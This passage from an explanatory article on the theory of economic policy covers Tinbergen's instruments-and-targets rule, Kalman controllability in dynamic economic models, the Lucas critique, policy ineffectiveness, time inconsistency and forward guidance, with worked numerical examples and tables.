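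Leakage makes the required changes larger. The capital requirement would have to rise by 10.9 points instead of 2.2, which no regulator is likely to attempt. The Basel rules, an international agreement on bank regulation, include a buffer that regulators can raise in a lending boom, but it is normally capped at 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If the regulator in the example stops at 2.5 points, lending growth slows by only 1 point. Using the interest rate to slow it by the other 3 points would bring the total fall in inflation to 1.9 points. The central bank then has one working instrument for two targets and has to decide, as in Theil's problem, how much inflation or employment it would give up for a lower risk of crisis.

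Sweden's central bank raised its policy rate from 0.25 to 2 per cent between July 2010 and July 2011, partly because it was worried about household debt, an approach known as leaning against the wind. Inflation then fell well below the 2 per cent target, partly because of the increases and partly because of the slump in the euro area, and by late 2014 the bank had cut the rate to zero. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor who had voted against the increases, argued that they had raised unemployment for little or no gain in financial stability.

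Higher interest rates can also endanger the financial system directly. Silicon Valley Bank, a large American lender, failed in March 2023 after rising rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme for banks and, ten days later, raised its policy rate again to bring down inflation. If it had assigned the interest rate to financial stability, it would have had reason to cut the rate that month, even though consumer prices were about 5 per cent higher than a year earlier.

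## Reaching targets over time and staying on them

A tax cut takes months or years to have its full effect, and during that time the economy is still responding to earlier policies. Tinbergen's rule leaves out these delays because it concerns a single period in which every effect has already occurred. For this reason, the American economist John Culbertson doubted that the rule had any clear use in stabilising an economy. He wrote that Tinbergen's framework "has to do with equilibrium values", while in practice each variable follows a pattern over time.

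Preston set out to refute this in his 1972 thesis and a 1974 article. Economists had been designing policies for moving economies since the 1950s, when A. W. Phillips borrowed methods from control engineering. But they mostly studied one target and one instrument, and did not ask under what conditions a successful policy exists. Preston found the missing condition in Rudolf Kalman's work on controllability. Neck writes in *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy* that economists came to interpret it as a dynamic counterpart of Tinbergen's condition.

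### Counting settings instead of instruments

The state of an economy is the list of variables whose present values affect its future, such as inflation, demand and the stock of debt. Let x(t) be the state in period t, with n variables, each measured as a deviation from the value it would have if the government left its instruments alone. A linear model of how the state changes is:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

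The matrix A holds the effects of this period's state on the next one, and B holds the effects of the instruments. If the economy starts at zero, the settings u(0) bring it to Bu(0) after one period. After two periods it is at ABu(0) + Bu(1), because the first settings have had time to work through the economy while the second have only just taken effect. After T periods, the state is:

x(T) = Bu(T−1) + ABu(T−2) + … + A^(T−1)Bu(0)

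This has the same form as Tinbergen's problem, Ru = b, with R replaced by the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(T−1)B]. This matrix has n rows and K × T columns, because each instrument counts once for every period in which the government sets it. By the theorem for the static case, the government can reach every state in T periods if and only if the matrix has rank n. If the economy starts at a state x(0) other than zero, its state after T periods also includes the term A^T x(0), which the government can calculate in advance and allow for.

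Waiting longer than n periods adds no new directions. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^n is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A, so any further columns are combinations of those already there. Kalman's condition is therefore that the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] must have rank n. An economy that meets this condition is dynamically controllable, meaning the government can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time.

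If B alone has rank n, the economy meets Kalman's condition, and the government can reach any state in one period. When the government keeps its instruments constant and the economy settles down, x = Ax + Bu, so x = (I − A)⁻¹Bu, where I is the identity matrix. The long-run multiplier matrix, (I − A)⁻¹B, has the same rank as B. So if every state variable is a target, an economy that is statically controllable is also dynamically controllable. Preston proved this in continuous time, where the same rank condition applies, and took it as his answer to Culbertson.

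The reverse does not hold, because a government may be able to steer many variables with one instrument by using it repeatedly. Even when B has only one column, n periods can supply n independent columns.

### One instrument and two targets

In the following invented economy, x₁ is inflation in percentage points and x₂ is demand in per cent, both measured from their starting levels. The only instrument, u, is a budget stimulus in per cent of national income:

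x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

Four-fifths of any rise in inflation and half of any extra demand persist into the next period. Each 1 per cent of extra demand also adds half a point to the next period's inflation. The columns B = (0, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.5) are not proportional, so the matrix [B AB] has rank two and the economy is dynamically controllable.

Suppose inflation is too low, and the government wants to raise it by one point without ending up with higher demand. It can do this in two periods:

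| Period | Inflation | Demand | Stimulus set in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | any |
| 3 | +0.8 | equal to the stimulus set in period 2 | |

The government raises demand above normal and then cuts it sharply, so that demand returns to normal just as inflation reaches its target. Preston sketched a similar manoeuvre for a country that wants internal and external balance but has only one instrument. The government first sets the instrument to put the economy on an indirect path, then resets it at the right moment so that the economy passes through the target.

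One period later, inflation falls back to 0.8 whatever the government does in period 2, because a new stimulus affects demand first and inflation only in the period after that. For inflation to stay constant, x₁ must equal 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂, which means that x₂ must equal 0.4x₁. The government can keep inflation one point higher only if it also keeps demand 0.4 per cent higher, which takes a stimulus of 0.2 in every period. It can therefore reach any combination of inflation and demand, but can stay only at those on the line x₂ = 0.4x₁.

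A static analysis would give the same line. A permanent stimulus of 1 eventually raises inflation by 5 and demand by 2, so the long-run multiplier matrix is a single column with rank one.

Preston's theory allowed for this. In it, the government first chooses a state that constant settings can sustain. If it has too few instruments to sustain the state it wants most, it settles for a compromise of the kind Theil studied. It then asks whether policy can bring the economy to the chosen state. In the example, it might choose inflation of +1 with demand of +0.4. It would set the stimulus at +2, then at −0.6, and from then on at 0.2, and the economy would reach that state in period 2 and stay there. An inherently unstable economy would need continued corrections after arriving, since any small disturbance would otherwise drive it away.

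### When one instrument cannot reach everything

A matrix of powers of A gives little idea of why an economy might fail Kalman's test, so Preston explained an equivalent one, which he called the coupling criterion. It involves rewriting the economy in terms of components that do not affect each other. In the example, demand is one such component, because it depends only on its own past and the stimulus. The other is the combination 3x₁ + 5x₂:

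3x₁(t+1) + 5x₂(t+1) = 0.8[3x₁(t) + 5x₂(t)] + 5u(t)

Left alone, this combination shrinks to 80 per cent of its size each period, while demand shrinks to 50 per cent. If all the components shrink or grow at different rates, the economy is controllable if and only if each component's equation contains at least one instrument. Here the stimulus appears in both equations, with coefficients of 5 and 1.

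An instrument can affect every variable and still fail this test. Suppose the government's only instrument is a sales tax, and a cut adds 1 per cent to demand but immediately lowers inflation by 5/3 of a point. The cut changes the combination 3x₁ + 5x₂ by −5 + 5 = 0, and the combination keeps shrinking by a fifth each period whatever happens to the tax. If the economy starts at zero, inflation and demand can move only in opposite directions and in a fixed ratio, so no sequence of tax changes can raise inflation while leaving demand unchanged.

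How much this matters depends on whether the unreachable component shrinks or grows by itself. If 80 per cent of it carries over each period, about a tenth of an initial disturbance is left after ten periods, so a government could wait for it to fade. If the component grew, the economy would move further and further from its targets, and the tax could not prevent this. Preston suggested that some persistent policy problems may arise because no available instrument can affect certain parts of an economy, and not only because governments lack data or skill.

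One instrument is also insufficient when separate components move at the same rate. For example, suppose two regions have no economic links, and half of any excess unemployment in each disappears every year. If a national tax cut lowers unemployment by 1 point in the first region and 2 in the second, its effects will stay in that proportion however the government times it. Preston proved that a government needs at least as many instruments as the largest number of separate components that share a rate. He saw no economic reason for instruments to be unable to affect some components, but thought only evidence could settle how often this happens. A model might also fail the test because of how economists had estimated it.

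These results led Preston to propose that governments use many of their instruments to choose the state in which the economy should come to rest, as Tinbergen's rule requires, and few of them to steer it there. A government might steer with a single instrument, or with several that it moved in fixed proportions. This would make policy much easier to design, since the calculations grow quickly with the number of instruments. Preston expected the simpler policy to perform worse or to use more resources, and he had no general rule for deciding when it was worthwhile.

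### Following a path

A central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target usually wants inflation to be near 2 per cent every year. In *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, Yuan and Miller (2013) draw on work by the engineers Roger Brockett and Mihajlo Mesarović to distinguish three kinds of controllability. Point controllability means that a policymaker can bring the target variables to their chosen values at a particular date. Path controllability means that the policymaker can make them follow any chosen path over a period. Asymptotic controllability means that the policymaker can bring them ever closer to their chosen values, even if they never reach those values.

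Path controllability brings back Tinbergen's count. Suppose that a government has K instruments and N targets, and that it gets d periods' grace for its first decisions to take effect. By period T it has chosen K × T settings. If it only has to hit the targets once, it must satisfy N equations, and with enough time even one instrument provides enough unknowns. If it has to hit them in every period after the first d, it must satisfy N × (T − d) equations, so it needs:

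N(T − d) ≤ KT

Dividing by T gives N(1 − d/T) ≤ K. As T grows, d/T shrinks towards zero, and the condition becomes N ≤ K. Each extra period gives the government K more settings to choose but also N more target values to hit, so a government with fewer instruments than targets eventually has more values to hit than settings to choose.

A short path can be an exception. With two targets, one instrument and two periods of grace, the formula allows T to be as large as 4. If the economy responds with enough delay, the government may be able to keep both targets on a chosen path for two periods by preparing the economy beforehand, but it cannot guarantee keeping them there longer.

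With one instrument and one target, a government may be able to keep the target on a chosen path for any length of time. The government in the example can hold inflation at +1 from period 2 onwards if it accepts whatever demand results. Kostarakos and Kotsios (2018), in *Fiscal policy design in Greece in the aftermath of the crisis*, developed a procedure for designing government spending rules that keep GDP exactly on a chosen path, and tested it on a model estimated for Greece.

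When every state variable is a target, the government can move from x(t) to a chosen x(t+1) only if the effect of a single round of settings, Bu(t), equals x(t+1) − Ax(t). It can do this for every choice of x(t+1) only if B has rank n, which is the static condition again. Wohltmann (1984), in *A Note on Aoki's Conditions for Path Controllability*, showed that the two conditions are also equivalent in continuous time for targets of this kind.

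In 1975 Masanao Aoki generalised Tinbergen's condition to dynamic models with a rank test for path controllability. Wohltmann corrected this result by showing that in continuous time an economy can pass the test without being path controllable, unless the government can use impulses, which are infinitely strong policy settings that last for an instant.

In a continuous version of the example, the government needs an impulse to follow some paths exactly. Demand determines how fast inflation changes, and the stimulus determines how fast demand changes. If the chosen path has inflation constant until Monday and rising steadily afterwards, demand has to jump on Monday. A finite stimulus can raise demand quickly but not instantly, so without an impulse the government can follow only a smoothed version of the path. Whether it can control inflation therefore depends on which paths it wants to follow.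 Wohltmann found the same dependence in linear models in general, although Tinbergen's count remained necessary in continuous time whatever paths and instruments he allowed.

Yuan and Miller studied a model of a central bank that has targets for inflation and output but faces a single relation between the two variables. They found that the bank can reach both targets in the long run if and only if the targets satisfy the long-run version of that relation, which is the counterpart of the line x₂ = 0.4x₁. Otherwise, the bank will miss at least one target on average, so Yuan and Miller advise choosing compatible targets.

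A government that cannot follow its preferred path can look for the nearest one by minimising a loss function that covers every period at once. Neck credits Robert Pindyck with pioneering this approach. Pindyck used a small quarterly model of the American economy and penalised departures from ideal paths for variables such as unemployment and inflation. From September 1972, Federal Reserve Board staff used similar methods to prepare recommendations for policymakers facing a trade-off between unemployment and inflation.

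### Whether arriving is enough

Dynamic controllability is open to criticism because a policymaker who can reach a target may not be able to hold it. *Controllability and the theory of economic policy* (1978), by the economists Lars Nyberg and Staffan Viotti, is critical of its use in economic policy. A finance minister who brings inflation to its target one year and loses it the next has not achieved much. To hold several targets on any chosen path, the minister still needs at least as many independent instruments as targets, so it is unclear what Kalman's condition adds to Tinbergen's rule.

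Buiter and Gersovitz (1981) defended dynamic controllability in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*. They argued that it is central to stabilisation policy and matters especially in "historical" models, that reaching a state can be of economic interest even if a government cannot stay there, and that the conditions for dynamic controllability are weaker than Tinbergen's.

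Early work on optimal policy supports the view that controllability is important. Preston disproved a claim by one group of economists that a policy which minimises a quadratic loss must make the economy unstable. Had the claim been true, Theil's approach would not have worked in a dynamic setting. Neck attributes the mathematical difficulties of that period to economists not yet having identified the conditions under which a stable optimal policy exists, one of which is controllability. Even so, Preston and Pagan (1982), in *Controllability properties of dynamic policy models*, complained that economists tended to treat controllability as a technicality with no intuitive meaning.

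A government sometimes needs only to reach a target, without holding it. To join the euro at its launch, Italy had to show a budget deficit of no more than about 3 per cent of GDP in 1997. It levied a special "tax for Europe", met the limit, and later refunded most of the tax. A government may likewise want high employment on the date of an election, though voters might dislike what follows.

The case is stronger in an economy where temporary events have permanent effects, which is one way to understand a "historical" model. Change the example so that inflation persists fully, with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.8:

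x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

The same two settings, +2 and −1, again bring inflation to +1 with demand back to normal, but this time inflation stays there without further action. The government has used one instrument for two periods to change one target permanently and leave the other where it started. A central bank in such an economy would bring down high inflation in the same way, with the signs reversed, causing one recession rather than keeping demand low permanently. A static analysis would miss this possibility because the economy cannot settle under any constant stimulus other than zero. The government can choose where inflation ends up, but it still cannot make inflation and demand follow whatever paths it chooses.

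The conditions are clearly weaker for reaching a state, as the original example shows. They are not always weaker for following a path, since Wohltmann found that the path and static conditions coincide when the targets are the state variables. For other targets, the path condition can be weaker, but the extra freedom may be of no practical use. In the objection to Mundell's model, for example, each rise in the interest rate attracts foreign money only once. The central bank then has path controllability over capital inflows without static controllability, but only if it lets the interest rate rise without limit.

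### The size of the swings

Kalman's test gives a yes or a no. It does not measure how far the instruments have to move or how long the journey should take, and the two are related. The government in the example can reach its target of higher inflation and unchanged demand in two periods, but it can also take longer. If it chooses the settings with the smallest sum of squares, the best policies are:

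| Periods allowed | Largest stimulus in any period | Final setting | Highest demand on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| 3 | +1.05 | −0.58 | +1.16 |
| 4 | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.95 |
| 8 | +0.34 | −0.24 | +0.63 |

A government that can wait eight periods needs about a sixth of the stimulus and causes less than a third of the overheating. Preston pointed out that in continuous time a government can move a controllable economy between any two states as quickly as it likes, but moving faster takes more resources. He concluded that there must be a shortest practical horizon, below which the demands on the public sector become excessive. As in the static case, limits on the instruments restrict which states the government can reach, and he gave interest-rate policy as an example.

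Some instruments produce even larger swings because they first work in the wrong direction. Economists often estimate that prices rise for a while after a central bank raises its interest rate, a result they call the price puzzle. Say that a rate one point higher adds 0.2 points to inflation in the current period and takes 0.3 points off in the next:

inflation(t) = 0.2u(t) − 0.3u(t−1)

A permanent rise of one point in the interest rate raises inflation by 0.2 points at first and lowers it by 0.1 in every later period, so the bank can achieve a lasting reduction if it accepts higher inflation at the start. To keep inflation exactly 0.1 points lower from the first period onwards, it must instead cut the rate by 0.5 points, because a cut lowers inflation at first. To offset the delayed effect of that cut, it has to lower the rate to 1.25 points below its starting level, then to 2.4 and then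 to 4.1. One instrument can control the path of one target, as Tinbergen's rule implies, but only with rate cuts that grow without limit.

If the bank keeps its rate within any limits, however wide, the weighted sum of inflation over time must be zero whatever policy it follows. The weights are 1 for the first period, 2/3 for the next, 4/9 for the one after that, and so on. For the permanent rise, the initial 0.2 balances later reductions with a weighted total of −0.2. In *No free lunch*, Thistle and Miller (2016) derived constraints of this type from what engineers call unstable zero dynamics. They consider these dynamics common in macroeconomic models. In models that have them, the discounted future values of certain variables must sum to zero whatever the government does. Their explanation also covers the classic account of money growth, in which faster money creation first lowers interest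 rates and later raises them.

In *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy*, Brock and Durlauf (2004) found a related limit on policy rules in dynamic linear models. Every rule involves trade-offs. A rule that reduces slow fluctuations, for example, can make faster ones larger.

### Interest rates in an estimated economy

Kollias and Leventides (2013), in *Optimal Control Indicators for the Assessment of the Influence of Monetary Policy*, estimated small models of the Czech Republic, Japan and the United Kingdom from 35 quarters of data for 1999 to 2007. Each model has two state variables, the deviations of GDP and unemployment from their trends, and only one instrument, the central bank's lending rate.

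In the Czech model, about 82 per cent of any gap in GDP persists into the next quarter, and a one-point change in the interest rate changes GDP by about 0.02 per cent. Kalman's matrix has rank two, so in principle the central bank can bring GDP and unemployment to any values within two quarters. But with these coefficients, it would have to change the interest rate by about 49 points to change GDP by 1 per cent without changing unemployment.

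Kollias and Leventides then hit each economy with a single large fall in GDP and looked for the interest rates that would minimise the sum of squared GDP gaps. They compared two ways of setting the rate. One was a path planned specifically for this shock. The other was a feedback rule, under which the bank sets the rate according to the observed state of the economy, here the previous quarter's GDP and unemployment. Compared with an interest rate of zero throughout, the loss fell by:

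| | Czech Republic | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule | 18% | 32% | 14% |
| Path planned for this shock | 65% | 51% | 39% |

The 65 per cent figure for the Czech Republic comes from a policy that no central bank could carry out. The loss figures imply a shock of about 3.7 per cent of GDP, and the planned path removes almost the whole gap after the first quarter. Since each percentage point of interest has an effect of 0.02 per cent, closing the gap that fast would take an interest rate of nearly 150 per cent. The calculation allowed such a rate because it ruled out negative interest rates but set no upper limit.

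The bank's interest rate starts at zero and can only go up, so the bank must be fighting the slump by raising it. Higher rates therefore increase GDP in the estimated Czech model, the opposite of what most economists believe. This may be due to the thermostat problem, since central banks tend to raise rates in booms, which makes high rates and high output appear together in the data. Kalman's test can't detect this kind of error, because a coefficient with the wrong sign raises the rank just as well as one with the right sign.

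American data from the 1970s produce a similar puzzle. Johansen and Juselius (2024), in *Inflation control in a CVAR model*, showed that a central bank can use its instrument to make a drifting inflation rate settle around a chosen value only if the instrument has a non-zero long-run effect on inflation. For the years when Arthur Burns and William Miller chaired the Federal Reserve, they found a significant but positive long-run effect. Taken literally, this means the Federal Reserve would have had to cut interest rates to bring inflation down.

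Chevillon and Kurita (2024), in *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?*, extended the method to climate policy, using yearly data on world output, consumption, carbon dioxide and temperature from the year 1000 to 2008. Their test shows that changes in economic activity can keep the global temperature around a chosen average. To hold it at its 1900 level, about 0.7°C below that of 2008, by restricting output and consumption alone, the world would have had to give up about 75 per cent of its 2008 GDP. If it had waited until 1950 to begin, the cost would have risen to about 90 per cent. These figures are very uncertain. Cleaner technology, the second instrument they considered, could have met the same target and paid for itself, provided that it cost less than half of 2008 GDP.

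## Policy when people anticipate it

Households and firms respond to the policies they expect as well as to current ones. A company that expects a tax credit for new machines next year, for example, may put off buying them until then. In the 1970s, economists drew three conclusions from this, each of which challenged a different part of Tinbergen's approach. Robert Lucas argued that the multiplier matrix R changes when a government changes the way it sets policy. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace argued that monetary policy cannot affect output if people foresee it, which lowers the rank of R. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even a government that knows R exactly will often want to break the promises on which its best policy depends.

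### Why the multipliers change

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) sets out what he calls, following Tinbergen, the theory of economic policy, and then attacks it. He argues that a model's equations describe decisions, such as how much to save or invest, which people base partly on their expectations. Those expectations depend on how the government usually sets its instruments. If the government adopts a new rule, people will change their expectations and then their decisions, so the coefficients will change too. An economist who treats R as fixed assumes that people's expectations about future policy stay the same when policy changes.

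One of Lucas's examples was an investment tax credit. Suppose a machine costs $100, capital costs the firm 14 per cent a year, and machines lose 15 per cent of their value each year. Using the machine for a year costs the firm $29, which is the price plus a year's interest ($114) minus what the machine is still worth ($85). A permanent credit of 10 per cent also lowers the price of every future machine, so used machines are worth a tenth less and the yearly cost falls by only $2.90.

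Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average. In a year without it, there is a one-in-five chance that machines will be cheaper next year, which raises the cost of buying now to $30.70. In a year with the credit, the firm pays $102.60 including interest and owns a machine that will be worth the full $85 when the credit ends, so the cost is $17.60. Switching on the credit therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit does, and in Lucas's model the effect on the desired stock of machines is larger by the same ratio. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust. The standard estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every credit as permanent.

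A model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be wrong about the effects of another. Lucas wrote that simulations with the main models of his day could "in principle, provide no useful information" about alternative policies. But he expected economists to be able to measure the effects of stable rules that the public understands, such as tax changes written into law. He also acknowledged that Tinbergen's discussion of "qualitative policy", meaning reforms that change an economy's structure, had anticipated some of this criticism.

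The rank condition remains valid under this critique because it applies to whatever matrix is correct under the new policy. But a finance ministry cannot get that matrix directly from data collected under the old policy.

### When anticipated policy does nothing

The argument that anticipated monetary policy is ineffective comes from Sargent and Wallace (1974), in *"Rational" Expectations, the Optimal Monetary Instrument and the Optimal Money Supply Rule*. A small model shows how it works. Let g be the gap between output and its normal level in per cent, π the inflation rate, πᵉ the rate that people expected, m the growth of the money supply, and v a shock to spending that averages zero:

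g = π − πᵉ

π + g = m + v

According to the first equation, output rises above normal only if prices rise faster than people expected. The second says that extra spending must show up either in prices or in output. Together they give:

g = (m + v − πᵉ)/2

π = (m + v + πᵉ)/2

Suppose that people know these equations and expect money growth of mᵉ. Their best forecast of inflation then satisfies πᵉ = (mᵉ + πᵉ)/2, so πᵉ = mᵉ. Output becomes g = (m − mᵉ + v)/2, and the effects of money growth are:

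| Effect on | Money growth up 1 point, as a surprise | Money growth up 1 point, anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Output (per cent) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Inflation (points) | +0.5 | +1 |

If the central bank follows a rule that everyone knows, only the second column applies. As in Tobin's example, adding instruments that also work through total spending would leave the rank at one. An economist who had estimated the first column from past surprises might advise 2 points of extra money growth every year to raise output by 1 per cent. This policy would raise inflation by 2 points without raising output.

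Responding to shocks does not help either. If 80 per cent of each spending shock carries over to the next year, the bank could try to offset the remainder by cutting money growth. But people can foresee both the remainder and the bank's response, so they adjust πᵉ for both. Output then moves by half of each year's new shock, whatever rule the bank follows.

Lucas's essay explains why output might respond only to surprises. A producer that sees the price of its goods rise cannot tell whether demand for them has increased or all prices are rising. If both kinds of price movement are equally variable, the producer attributes half of an unexpected rise to its own market and produces more. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, the producer attributes only a quarter to its own market, so even surprises have half as much effect on output.

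The result depends on more than good forecasting. Buiter (1980), in *The Role of Economic Policy After the New Classical Macroeconomics*, separated rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as the true model allows, from the argument's other assumptions. Two of these were that prices adjust at once to all available information and that the government has no information the public lacks. He thought prices adjusted this way in few real markets.

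Changing either assumption in the small model restores some power to the central bank. If earlier contracts fix half of all wages and prices, so that they cannot respond to πᵉ, an anticipated one-point rise in money growth raises output by a third of a per cent. If the bank sees the year's spending shock before anyone else, it can cancel the shock completely by setting m = −v. Buiter accepted Lucas's point that a model's coefficients depend on policy, but rejected the conclusion that policy is powerless.

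### A promise worth breaking

Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. If people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who expect this have little reason to stay away. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the policymaker will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this can happen even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a greedy government or a conflict between social groups.

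The same problem arises in the small model if the central bank wants zero inflation and output 2 per cent above normal, with a loss of π² + (g − 2)². For simplicity, suppose that there are no shocks and the bank chooses inflation directly:

| | Inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises zero inflation and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
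| People expect the bank to do what suits it | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Once people expect zero inflation, the bank does better by creating some. People who understand this expect inflation of 2 per cent, the only rate at which the bank has no reason to surprise them. The bank ends up with a loss of 8, but the loss would have been 4 if it had been able to commit to zero inflation.

The bank is tempted to break its promise on inflation because it has one instrument for two targets and can reach its output target only through surprise inflation. Suppose the government also had an employment subsidy that raised output by 2 per cent at any inflation rate. The bank could then meet both targets exactly by choosing zero inflation, and it would gain nothing by breaking its promise.

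Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should commit themselves to rules, and in some models the best rule is a fixed path for the instruments. Buiter agreed that policies chosen afresh each year are worse than the best plan, but he showed that under uncertainty, some feedback rule always beats the best fixed path. The government can commit itself and still be flexible by promising in advance how it will respond to each new shock.

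### Announcements as extra columns

If people respond to future policy, a policymaker can use announcements to influence the economy today. Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella (2011), in *A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies*, worked out when this makes more targets reachable. In their model, this period's outcomes depend on last period's outcomes, the outcomes expected next period, and the current instrument settings. They solve the equations for all periods together to get one large multiplier matrix, in which block R(t, j) contains the effects of period j's settings on period t's targets. The blocks with j later than t contain the effects of announcements, and are zero if people don't look ahead.

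The following two-year example has one instrument, the interest rate i. Everything is measured from its normal level, and everyone expects the economy to be back to normal after the second year:

g₁ = g₂ − i₁ + π₂ and π₁ = π₂ + 0.5g₁

g₂ = −i₂ and π₂ = 0.5g₂

Households spend less this year if they expect a weaker economy next year, or if the interest rate is high compared with expected inflation. Firms raise prices by less this year if they expect lower inflation next year. Solving the equations gives:

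| Effect on | This year's rate, up 1 point | Next year's rate, announced now, up 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Output this year | −1 | −1.5 |
| Inflation this year | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Output next year | 0 | −1 |
| Inflation next year | 0 | −0.5 |

The first two rows have rank two, so the central bank can choose both output and inflation this year with a single instrument. Suppose a rise in oil prices adds 1 point to this year's inflation, and the bank wants to offset it without lowering output. It can cut its rate by 3 points now and announce a rate 2 points above normal for next year. The prospect of a slump next year holds down prices today, and the cut keeps people spending.

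Hughes Hallett and colleagues state the general condition for reaching N targets in the first period, with a plan that covers at least N periods:

rank [R(1,1), R(1,2), …, R(1,N)] = N

In a backward-looking economy, the policymaker can use only R(1,1) in the first period. A government with one instrument and dynamic controllability may therefore have to wait N periods to reach N targets. Announcements can remove this wait, but a government that wants to hit every target in every period still needs as many instruments as targets, as Tinbergen's rule requires. The table above has four rows but only two columns, so the bank can choose at most two of the four outcomes freely.

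### Whether people would believe the announcement

Hughes Hallett and colleagues claim that time inconsistency is "an exception rather than the rule" and does not undermine their condition. They argue that a policymaker who can reach its preferred values has no reason to choose anything worse, so the public can expect it to follow through.

In the oil-price example, this year's inflation can no longer be changed once next year arrives. Raising the rate by 2 points would then lower output by 2 per cent and inflation by 1 point with no remaining benefit, so a bank that wants both at their normal levels will leave the rate alone. Households that foresee this will ignore the announcement. That removes the second column of the table and leaves the bank with one instrument for two targets.

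Hughes Hallett and colleagues accept that a policymaker may never do what it announces, but reply that this does not matter as long as people expect it to. In the example, they assume what they need to prove, since people have no reason to expect the rise.

Their claim does hold for other targets. Suppose the bank wants to keep output unchanged this year and lower inflation by 1 point next year, and has no target for output next year. The same two settings, −3 and then +2, achieve this. Next year the bank will still need the higher rate to reach its inflation target, so people can believe the announcement. An announcement is credible without commitment if the policymaker will still need the announced setting when the time comes. The rank condition can't distinguish the two cases, because R is the same in both.

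A bank that cares equally about all four outcomes faces a less extreme version of the problem. If its loss is the sum of their squares, its best policy without announcements is to raise the rate by 0.4 points this year, which gives a loss of 0.80. If people believe its announcements, it can instead cut the rate by 0.07 points this year and promise a rate 0.28 points above normal next year. This lowers the loss to 0.69, but the bank will want to break this promise too.

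Hughes Hallett and colleagues concede that a policymaker needs commitment when the rank condition fails or when the required actions cost too much. In one of their models, a central bank with one instrument could reach four targets in the current year only by also announcing interest rates for the next three years, and they admit that such announcements may not be credible. Their theorem is best read as showing what announcements could achieve if people believed them.

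Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets*, also separate controllability from credibility. They note that standard models of monetary policy meet Kalman's rank condition for controllability, but that the usual way of solving these models relies on the central bank threatening to let inflation run out of control if it ever leaves its target. They do not think anyone would believe this threat, so they prefer models in which the bank optimises and has some chance of being held to its earlier plan.

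### The turn away from control methods

The three challenges changed what economists worked on. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that economists quickly adopted new methods from control engineering in the 1950s and 1960s, then largely stopped using them for stabilisation policy between 1975 and 1993. Lucas, Kydland and Prescott knew these methods well and used them to model households and firms. Chatelain and Ralf believe the three left out the methods that would have helped governments because they had taken sides in an older dispute over whether governments should try to smooth out booms and recessions.

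Chatelain and Ralf call both the Lucas critique and the time-inconsistency argument "over-statements". They accept that the thermostat problem makes an instrument's effects hard to estimate, but not impossible, and argue that economists could have put more work into the estimation, as engineers did. They also reject the view that a government using feedback rules can never be credible. The economist John Taylor later called the period a "dark age" for practical policy models. Chatelain and Ralf say it ended with the success of the rule Taylor proposed in 1993, under which a central bank raises its interest rate when inflation or output is too high.

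Lucas's text partly supports Chatelain and Ralf's history. He makes the sweeping claim that simulations contain no useful information, but his examples show errors that an economist can work out and correct. Chatelain and Ralf also attribute motives to the economists they criticise. These are harder to establish, because the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had given economists other reasons to doubt the old models.

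### Evaluating policy from surprises

Recent work tries to answer Lucas's critique without a complete model of how people form their plans. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, assume that households and firms care about the expected path of the interest rate but not the reason for it. A new policy rule then has the same effects as a set of surprise announcements, all made today, that produce the same expected path under the old rule. Economists can therefore combine the measured effects of such surprises to predict what the new rule would do.

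Suppose the oil shock in the two-year example adds 1 point to inflation this year and half a point next year. If the bank leaves its rate alone, inflation is 1.75 this year and 0.5 next year, and output is 0.5 above normal this year and normal next year. The two columns of the table are enough to work out what would happen if the bank instead always set its rate at 1.5 times inflation. They give two equations, i₁ = 1.5π₁ and i₂ = 1.5π₂, and the solution is a rate of 1.04 this year and 0.43 next year, with inflation of 0.69 this year.

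An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha needs only the first column. It imposes the new rule through a fresh surprise each year. In the example, it predicts inflation of 1.00 this year because people do not expect next year's higher rate until it happens. McKay and Wolf found the same kind of error when they tested the method on a much larger model. Adding a second type of surprise made the prediction more accurate, and using the full set made it exact.

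The economist needs one independent surprise for every period, as with the eight-quarter path in Kitagawa and Martinalli's study. This spanning condition is Tinbergen's rule, with the interest rates as the targets and the surprises as the instruments. *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) singles out this use of news about future policy as a key feature of the method. The condition is hard to meet because central banks seldom surprise people about interest rates several years ahead.

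McKay and Wolf used two kinds of US monetary policy surprise, one that moved interest rates briefly and one that moved them gradually. Because they had fewer kinds of surprise than periods, they chose the combination that came closest to the new rule, as Theil's policymaker does with too few instruments. They tested five policies after a shock to investment. The approximation was close for four, including one that stabilises output, but poor for the fifth, a constant interest rate.

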